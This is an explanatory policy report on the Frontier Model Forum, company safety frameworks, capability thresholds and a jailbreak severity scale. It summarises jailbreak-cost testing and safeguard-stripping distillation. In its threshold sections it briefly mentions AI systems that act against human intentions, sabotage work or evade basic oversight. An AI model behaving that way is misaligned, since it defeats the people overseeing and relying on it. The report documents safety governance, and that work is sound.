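# The Frontier Model Forum and Industry Technical Standards as a De Facto International Minimum for Frontier AI

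## What a minimum standard for frontier AI is, and who writes one

A minimum standard for frontier AI is a set of safety requirements that every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), has to meet, whatever country it works in. No treaty sets binding requirements of this kind. Developers have instead followed practices largely written by themselves, in published safety policies, technical reports and promises to governments. Much of this work runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A practice becomes a de facto standard if enough developers follow it without any law requiring it, and that standard amounts to an international minimum if no important developer falls below it.

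Which developers count as important depends on how the frontier is defined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A new model can therefore qualify without matching the best current one. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies. Lawmakers tend to use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes as easy to count and hard to fake. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the European threshold. Far fewer models are above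 the American one.

### The case for a floor

Testing a model for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse take staff, computing power and time. Suppose two rival developers each have a model nearly ready, and a thorough check would delay release by two months. If both check, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it loses customers to the rival that launched two months earlier. Each company does better by skipping the check, whatever it expects the other to do, so both release unchecked models even if both would have preferred that everyone check. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in regulation the result is called a race to the bottom. Governments face a similar problem. A country that imposes demanding duties on developers may see them move abroad or fall behind competitors in a laxer country, so each government has a reason to require less. Under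 a minimum standard, a company knows its rivals must also check, so it gives up little by checking.

The argument is incomplete because safety work can also save a developer money. A developer whose model helps someone carry out an attack may lose customers and end up in court, so some testing pays for itself. The dilemma is strongest when the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, as in a biological attack. That is a reason for a minimum standard to start with the most severe risks.

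Safeguards differ a great deal between developers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models, meaning to get past their safeguards, and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up under identical test conditions, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An attacker needs only one weak model, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on safeguards protected the public less than it would have if the other developers had matched it. The test does not show whether competition caused the gap, since a company may also have weak safeguards through inexperience or misjudgement. Forum membership does not explain the gap either, since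 Google is a member and xAI is not. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that at least one developer already runs in production. This suggests that the obstacle to a minimum standard is less technical difficulty than getting every developer to adopt defences that some already use.

Copying further weakens the position of careful developers. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee about industrial-scale adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, against the terms of the company that owns the teacher. The student gains the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards, according to Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. A developer that doesn't follow the minimum standard can thus benefit from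 the research of those that do without paying for the same safety work. The companies that fund the Forum could also lose business to such copies, so they have a commercial reason as well as a public one to warn about them.

Both governments and developers are now calling for common rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, and that a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down and called for national and international standards. A developer caught in the dilemma would ask for rules that bind its rivals, but so would one that expected to write the rules itself.

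### Laws, standards, reports and policies

The documents that might make up a floor differ in who writes them and in what a developer risks by ignoring them.

| Document | Who writes it | What follows if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one | A public authority can penalise the developer |
| Formal standard | A standards body such as ISO, under published rules on participation, comment and consensus | Nothing directly; the developer may lose a certificate or a contract, or breach a law that refers to the standard |
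| Best-practice report | An industry group, public agency or research organisation, by whatever procedure it chooses | Criticism at most |
| Company policy | The company, which can also rewrite it | Criticism, unless a law holds the company to its own text |

Laws, company frameworks and formal standards can overlap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where danger is imminent. The state requires the framework, but the company writes most of its contents. A formal standard may follow. Meserole pointed Congress to INCITS 594, a project on managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI at INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology.

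Company policies are the most detailed of these documents on frontier risk and the easiest to change. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides.

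### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024 after showing that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development, according to the Forum's welcome announcement. The same six were members when Meserole testified on 4 June 2026, and the membership appears not to have changed since. Rijo found six companies on the Forum's list in October. In November the Forum released a scheme for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which announced the scheme, included statements of support from every member except Meta. The missing statement is weak evidence that Meta has left, and no report of its leaving has surfaced.

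The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. To advance the science, it now manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founders set up with philanthropic donors in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, which developers can use to see how much practical help a model would give. To share information, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

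The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue, from member fees, of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, though it has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole cited that policy when he declined to recommend specific policy measures to Congress. Its operating board has one representative from each member company, and four of the six board members in the annual report hold policy or global-affairs posts. The founders' 2023 announcement, in the Forum's *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to guide strategy, but the Forum's current account of its governance describes only the executive director and the operating board.

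The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three criteria for joining. First, a company must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and supporting safety research that includes third-party evaluations. This record must also include review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though the company need not show that they have ever delayed or suspended one. Third, it must take part in the Forum's work and fund it for at least three years. The page sets no penalty for a member that later falls short of these criteria.

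The Forum deliberately concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Its work on testing also covers some kinds of autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Discrimination, privacy, copyright and jobs are outside that focus, so even a perfect minimum standard based on Forum practice would not address most of what people argue about in AI regulation. The narrow scope makes agreement easier, since no company wants its model to help build a weapon.

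The Forum is even narrower geographically. All six members are American companies, and all five formal public comments in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list went to US government bodies. It has occasionally engaged outside the US, for example by holding an event on global alignment of standards alongside France's AI summit in February 2025.

### Where frontier AI frameworks came from

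The document the Forum has done most to standardise is the frontier AI framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. METR, a non-profit outside the Forum that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, with a ladder of safety levels loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. Under these policies, if tests find a given dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. This appeals to companies partly because they bear the heaviest costs only once a model has the ability.

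Frameworks spread after governments took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, the UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made around an AI summit in Seoul. By the Frontier Model Forum's count, more than a dozen developers published frameworks after signing. METR lists twelve companies with published policies. They are the six Forum members, Magic, NVIDIA, xAI, Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea.

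The frameworks share a basic structure, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) traces to the Seoul commitments. A developer identifies key risks, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for more scrutiny or safeguards), tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards where it has. The Forum refined a practice that others had started. Its first brief on the frameworks' components came out in November 2024, more than a year after Anthropic's policy and nearly six months after Seoul, although its annual report claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks.

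### Other bodies that write or test

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote on the texts. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute does the same for the British government. METR, an independent organisation, evaluates models and reviews developers' safety claims. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a self-regulator, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic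 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Five conditions for a floor

This report applies its own five-part test, which none of these bodies uses. Each part addresses one place where the race to the bottom can restart. A body of practice may do well on some parts and fail others. For instance, a national law can carry heavy penalties but not cover half the developers.

- Common content: developers must mean the same thing by a threshold and respond to it with comparable safeguards. If one company acts when a model can help a novice make a weapon and another waits until it can help an expert, they have different rules under one heading.
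- Coverage: the standard must reach every developer able to build a model that poses the risk, including those that would never apply to join an industry group.
- Survival under competition: the obligation must still hold when honouring it costs a company customers or its lead. A policy that a company can loosen the week before a release fails here, however strict the current wording.
- Outside checking: someone other than the developer must have enough access to find out whether it has complied. Supporting third-party evaluations in general, as Forum members must, is a weaker requirement than letting an outsider examine each new model.
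- Consequences: falling short must cost a developer more than complying would have. The cost need not be a fine, since exclusion from a market or the loss of insurance or large customers could do the same work, but the developer has to expect it before it decides.

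## How the Frontier Model Forum turns company practice into shared guidance

The Frontier Model Forum develops shared guidance through four workstreams. According to its *Annual Report*, they cover biological risk, cyber risk, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks. Specialists from the member companies compare what their firms do, and the Forum publishes the practices they share. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies attended the biology workstream's "bi-monthly" working group, whose discussions fed into three papers between December 2024 and May 2025.

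Most of the Frontier Model Forum's publications are issue briefs, which are short papers on a single question, such as what companies mean by red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Its technical reports are longer and explain how companies put an idea into practice. The Forum lists 18 briefs published between October 2023 and July 2026, and five technical reports published between April 2025 and February 2026.

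| Subject | Issue briefs | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | July and December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Capability thresholds | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Safeguards against misuse | None before the report | June 2025 |
| Third-party assessment | None before the report | August 2025 |
| Cyber risk | November 2024, on using AI for defence | February 2026 |
| Biological risk | Five, from December 2024 to July 2026 | None by September 2026 |

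Testing and thresholds each went from a brief to a technical report, thresholds in four months. But the general report on safeguards came out a month before the brief on safeguards against biological misuse. Biology has the most briefs but no technical report of its own, so a subject can be well developed without one.

The Forum also sometimes makes submissions to government before publishing its own guidance. On 9 March 2026 it answered questions from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It published its own brief on that subject in June. On adversarial distillation it followed the usual order, publishing a brief in February 2026 before Meserole testified in June. The Forum came closest to formal standard-setting in September 2025, when it commented on NIST's outline for a standard on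 testing and evaluating AI.

### What the documents claim to be

The Frontier Model Forum describes its earliest technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), as a "snapshot of current practices" and a "field-wide perspective", not an account of how any single organisation works. Readers therefore can't treat every method in the report as a promise by every member, or check a particular company against it.

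The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members already use alongside ones they are only researching, and includes the known limitations of these approaches. Readers cannot assume from the report that a particular company has a particular safeguard in place. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) outlines "current approaches" and leaves important questions open. One of them is baselining, the choice of what to compare a model with when assessing how much extra help it gives an attacker. The Forum suggested that common industry practice might help settle this question. It also said that deciding which risks are worth taking for the benefits requires public discussion.

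The Forum's language is firmer on biological risk. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) drew on discussions among member companies and "the wider biosafety community". In its annual report, the Forum said this brief highlighted "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk. This is a stronger claim than a snapshot of current practice, because it implies that companies also agree on where the threshold should be.

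The membership criteria do not require a company to follow any brief or report, so these documents are not binding. They do contain advice. In the cyber report, for example, the Forum writes that companies "should" set out the steps an attacker would have to take and keep their picture of likely attackers up to date. It mixes such advice with descriptions of what "some" or "several" firms do.

### The cyber report of February 2026

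The report on managing advanced cyber risks, published on 13 February 2026, was the first in the technical series to deal with a single kind of danger. It illustrates how the Forum reaches consensus and how broad the term's meaning is.

The Frontier Model Forum said that the report came out of "expert discussions among FMF member firms". It credited no outside participants, though it had credited the wider community for the biosafety brief nine months earlier. The Forum did cite outside work, recommending established tools such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and listing dozens of published tests by universities, government institutes and companies.

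The core of the report is a table that reproduces each member's cyber thresholds verbatim, as they stood in January 2026. The Forum found two recurring ideas: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack by itself. It treated this overlap as consensus, although each of the six companies kept its own wording and number of levels. The Forum first described an industry consensus, then stretched the claim by attributing the convergence to "the cybersecurity community". Its evidence was the six companies' frameworks, which don't show whether security professionals elsewhere agree.

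Members also reached a "preliminary consensus" on some points about evidence. The Forum advised developers to combine several kinds of evidence, rather than rely on one test, when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It named five abilities to look for, including planning an attack and finding a previously unknown software flaw. It acknowledged that the right combination of evidence "remains unclear", and it did not say how many of the five abilities a model must have or how well it must perform, so two developers could follow this advice, get identical results and still reach opposite decisions.

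The Forum acknowledged several unsettled questions. Many thresholds depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant" help, and the Forum wrote that each company has to judge what this means, which makes their benchmarks harder to compare. Several thresholds mention well-defended targets, but members had little agreement on what good security consists of. They also had not settled how test scores translate into real-world risk, or whether a little help to many novices should count the same as a lot of help to one attacker.

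The tests also varied. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model solves hacking puzzles in an isolated environment. Developers give their models different tools and instructions, and the Forum conceded that the lack of a standard method makes it difficult to compare results across companies. It also listed nine public cyber benchmarks that members had cited in their reports. Three members cited Cybench and three cited SWE-bench Verified, but each of the other seven was cited by only one member. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that the companies' concerns were more similar than their ways of measuring them.

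In the published report, the Forum invited researchers and organisations to email if they wanted to help refine and harmonise the frameworks. It set no deadline and did not promise to publish or answer the comments, and by September it had listed no revised edition. Outsiders could influence the next report, but they had no opportunity to object to this one before it came out.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

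The jailbreak scale that the Forum released in November 2026 began instead at one company, Anthropic, after a dispute with the US government. In June 2026, US export controls led to a brief suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a common way to score jailbreaks on 30 June, in the same post that announced the model's return. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that the episode had exposed the lack of a consistent approach to judging and responding to jailbreaks. The company was already working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so four of the Forum's six members had worked on it before the Forum published anything. A draft was public by 3 July, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

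Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the things the Forum's version grades. These closely match three of the four dimensions in Anthropic's draft, which explains the reasoning behind each one. The Forum's scoring may differ from the draft in detail.

| Dimension | What it scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
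| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works across many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs once they know the technique | The attacker does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
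| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak might offer real help to a professional hacker but be so awkward to operate that few hackers could use it.

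An assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

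Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that gives experts powerful help but is very hard to find can get the same total as one that gives modest help and is widely available online. Most people responsible for security would treat these differently. The power to raise a level only partly solves this, because it depends on the assessor noticing the problem.

Anthropic's examples show how much the rating depends on the date. They concern Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, the rating would have been serious. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. This keeps developers from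 spending effort on things anyone can already do, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because rival models have become more dangerous.

The jailbreak scale's design comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used since 2005 to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, maintains it. CVSS also sorts its scores into none, low, medium, high and critical, and it combines the damage a flaw could do with the ease of exploiting it. A flaw that does no damage scores zero, as does a jailbreak with no capability gain. The basic CVSS score is meant to stay constant over time, while a jailbreak's capability gain falls as other tools catch up. CVSS also leaves the availability of attack code out of its basic score, whereas the jailbreak scale includes discoverability and so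 mixes how bad a jailbreak is with how likely someone is to use it.

CVSS scores are also useful because people other than the software's maker can calculate and publish them, as NIST has long done in its public database of flaws. Jailbreak reports have no equivalent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complained in August 2026 that developers dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he is well placed to know how companies respond, though FAR.AI would benefit from stronger reporting rules. A common scale lets both sides describe severity in the same terms, but it does not settle whose score counts when they disagree.

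Most members have stated support for the Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks, but no public report has surfaced of a developer or government using it on an actual jailbreak. The most obvious place to start using it would be among the members themselves. Their information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, and a company could use a shared rating to decide how urgently to act on a competitor's warning.

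### How this differs from formal standard-setting

Governments looking for a ready-made technical rule may treat the Forum's guidance as though a standards body had written it, so comparing the Forum with such a body matters even though it does not present itself as one.

International trade law offers a test for bodies that write international standards. In 2000 the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, which deals with product rules that can obstruct trade, adopted six principles for them. The principles matter partly because WTO rules generally expect governments to base their own technical regulations on such standards.

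| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | How the Forum compares |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce work early, make drafts available and take account of written comments | Partly meets it: the Forum publishes finished texts and invites comments afterwards |
| Openness | Let the relevant bodies of all WTO members join on equal terms | Does not meet it: only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join |
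| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile the views of everyone concerned | Does not meet it: the consensus is among six American suppliers |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and new science, without distorting competition | Meets it on the science; the effect on competition is a separate dispute |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies | Largely meets it: the Forum reuses existing security tools and comments on NIST's drafts |
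| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part | Does not meet it: the Forum has no published programme for this |

The United States has a similar test for its own agencies. Circular A-119 of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, last revised in 2016, tells agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards written specially for the government. The bodies that write these standards must be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates. They must follow due process, with public procedures and enough time to review drafts, and offer a way to appeal. They must also work by consensus, which the circular defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, and consider objections fairly.

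Under this definition, the Forum mainly lacks balance. Its members may well reach general agreement, perhaps more, but they all belong to one interest group. Smaller developers, customers and the people whom an attack would harm have no vote, and the Forum has published no procedure for them to appeal. "Consensus" in a Forum report therefore means something different from "consensus" in the circular, even if a process that met the circular's definition would have produced the same text.

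The best argument for the Forum's approach is speed. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, because national bodies comment and vote on successive drafts. The Forum produced its five technical reports in ten months. Speed matters a great deal in cybersecurity because, as the Forum has pointed out, a capability that is advanced today may soon be a routine part of defence. A threshold that took three years to agree could easily apply to models that nobody uses any more.

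The other argument is expertise. Developers see models' test results before release and how people try to misuse the models afterward, and few outsiders see either. Some of this information is too dangerous to discuss in an open committee. In March 2025 the Forum published a scheme for sorting biological test results into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. A body that had to publish every draft and comment would struggle to write detailed guidance on such tests.

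These reasons support including developers more strongly than they support excluding others. Formal committees also rely on company engineers. The biology workstream handled some of the most sensitive information, yet it brought in outside experts and still contributed to three briefs in under five months. Anthropic asked for criticism of the jailbreak scale, which still went from a public draft to a Forum release in a little over four months. The Forum could publish its own drafts for comment, explain how it answered objections, and still finish in far less than three years. Admitting members from other countries and with other interests would be harder because the companies would have to share control over the guidance.

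## Capability thresholds: what companies have agreed and what each still decides

Safeguards matter most when a model could do serious harm, so developers need a way to decide when a model has become that dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum described their usual method in its June 2025 report on risk thresholds. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer studies the risk more closely and strengthens its protections. The developer then applies a residual-risk threshold to decide whether the protected model is safe enough to train further or release. Companies use their own names for these steps, such as Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" for its main capability thresholds.

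For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still uses, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and can't release it until safeguards against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to require, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold when it can help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. The framework has no safeguards for that level yet, so OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified some.

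This arrangement sets the trigger before any launch date is at stake, but deciding whether a model has reached the threshold still takes judgement. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, explains that passing some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but failing them doesn't prove that the model has it. The company has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A less cautious developer could decide from the same results that the model was below the threshold.

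The companies agree even less about residual risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires safeguards to reduce the risk to that of a model that could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists factors to weigh, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. None of these tests contains a number for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different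 ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could therefore agree that their models had crossed the same capability threshold and still make different decisions about release.

The companies also apply the residual-risk test at different times. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires adequate safeguards on a model's use before releasing it to outsiders, but not for internal use or further training, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with its own staff. OpenAI and Meta also apply their tests during development once a model reaches their highest threshold.

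### Which risks the frameworks cover

The Forum listed four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier AI framework. The model must add to the danger beyond what a search engine already does. The possible harm must be severe and large in scale, with a credible path to it. The harm must also happen too quickly, or be too permanent, to put right afterwards. Most frameworks therefore exclude slow disasters, however large. Meta acknowledges this and leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. OpenAI has a similar list, drawn partly from Meta's earlier framework, and adds that it must be able to measure the ability in question. That keeps the framework practical, but a danger can then not get the strictest treatment because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

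The Forum found an emerging consensus on three domains:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model could help people with few resources do what only a few well-resourced groups could do before.
- Advanced cyber attack, where a model could help people attack critical infrastructure, or sharply reduce the skill that an attack takes.
- Autonomous behaviour, where AI systems could act against human intentions, or speed up AI research so much that oversight can't keep pace. It has no historical precedent, so developers have the least to go on.

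The Frontier Model Forum wrote that its members' frameworks all covered "two or more" of the three domains. Any two members therefore had at least one domain in common, but six companies could meet this description with no domain common to all. In its later cyber report, in February 2026, the Forum wrote that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

That has already become less true, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The July 2026 version sets four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for the automation of research. Anthropic still works on cyber misuse, as its jailbreak scale shows, but it no longer ties that work to a threshold in its main safety policy.

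More companies have also begun to cover autonomous behaviour over the same period. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, in an update that its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called more rigorous. At least four of the six members now cover some version of this risk, though they define it differently. OpenAI watches for models that can speed up AI research, including their own improvement. Google DeepMind watches for that too, and for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. Meta is concerned with developers losing the ability to test a model before release or monitor it afterwards. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system, so the same model could cross the threshold at one company but not at another.

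Some frameworks also cover only part of the weapons domain. Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified and an AI company can't fully study it. Google DeepMind covers all four kinds of weapon. It also has a fourth domain, harmful manipulation, for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and describes that threshold as exploratory.

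Companies also differ on how bad an event has to be. The Forum noted in 2025 that developers had no standard figure, and gave tens of billions of dollars in damage as a rough guide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, less than a hundredth of the framework's dollar figure.

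### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Most capability thresholds concern the extra help a model gives, so a developer has to decide what to compare the model with. It can use a static baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, or it can judge marginal risk, as the jailbreak scale does, against whatever exists at the time of the decision.

The choice can matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1.0% a year, and a model crosses a threshold if it adds at least 0.5 percentage points. One or more companies then release five models in succession, each slightly more capable than the last and each adding another 0.4 points to the yearly risk.

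| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the static baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points: trips the threshold |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

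If developers judge marginal risk, none of the five models crosses the threshold, and the yearly risk triples without anyone breaking a rule. The Forum calls this risk creep. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1.0% gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one attack, and a yearly risk of 3.0% gives about 26%. With a static baseline, the second model crosses the threshold, and its developer has to add safeguards or withhold it. In general, a marginal test with a threshold of *t* points allows *n* releases to add almost *n* × *t* points in total. A static baseline keeps the total increase below *t*, provided that every developer uses the same baseline and responds when a model crosses the threshold.

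The case for marginal risk is clear when a sixth company releases a model exactly as capable as the fifth company's, with equally weak safeguards. Attackers gain almost nothing, because they can already use the fifth model. Measured against the static baseline, however, the sixth model is 2.0 points over, so its developer must add strong safeguards that would barely inconvenience an attacker. The Forum similarly warned in its report that a static baseline could handicap careful developers while others carried on with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards. A static baseline also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI, such as better defences against a disease.

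But the sixth company's safeguards would matter a great deal if the fifth company later fixed or withdrew its model. If each developer treats the others' weak safeguards as a reason to keep its own weak, none has a reason to strengthen them first. Another problem, which the Forum acknowledged, is that an irresponsible company can move the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Risk creep would also be harder to see in practice than in the table. The Forum describes most estimates of frontier AI risk as qualitative, and no developer can measure a yearly risk to a tenth of a percentage point, so a string of small increases could easily pass unnoticed.

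Several companies combine the two approaches, using a fixed comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous and a marginal one to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and its threshold for AI research uses its researchers' productivity in 2024. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI of 2023. In these frameworks, a model doesn't stop counting as dangerous just because many others can do the same things. Rivals' models can still affect the company's later decision about how much protection is enough.

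### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The Forum's 2025 report quoted each member's rule on competitors, but some of that wording is now out of date. The table uses the newest published frameworks for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. For Amazon and Microsoft, it uses the 2025 wording, which may have changed since.

| Company | Date of wording | What happens when a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards |
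|---|---|---|
| Amazon | June 2025 | No separate rule; the company compares its model with existing tools and public research |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Anthropic may rely on the comparison, but must explain it publicly and get approval from its board and a separate trust |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | The company may count the rival's weakness in favour of release, and may accept lower security |
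| Meta | April 2026 | The threshold table makes no exception; safeguards must still bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | No separate rule; the company compares its model with available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its requirements on four conditions |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for adjusting the company's requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism when it came out, and Fortune (2025) sought a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life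 Institute.

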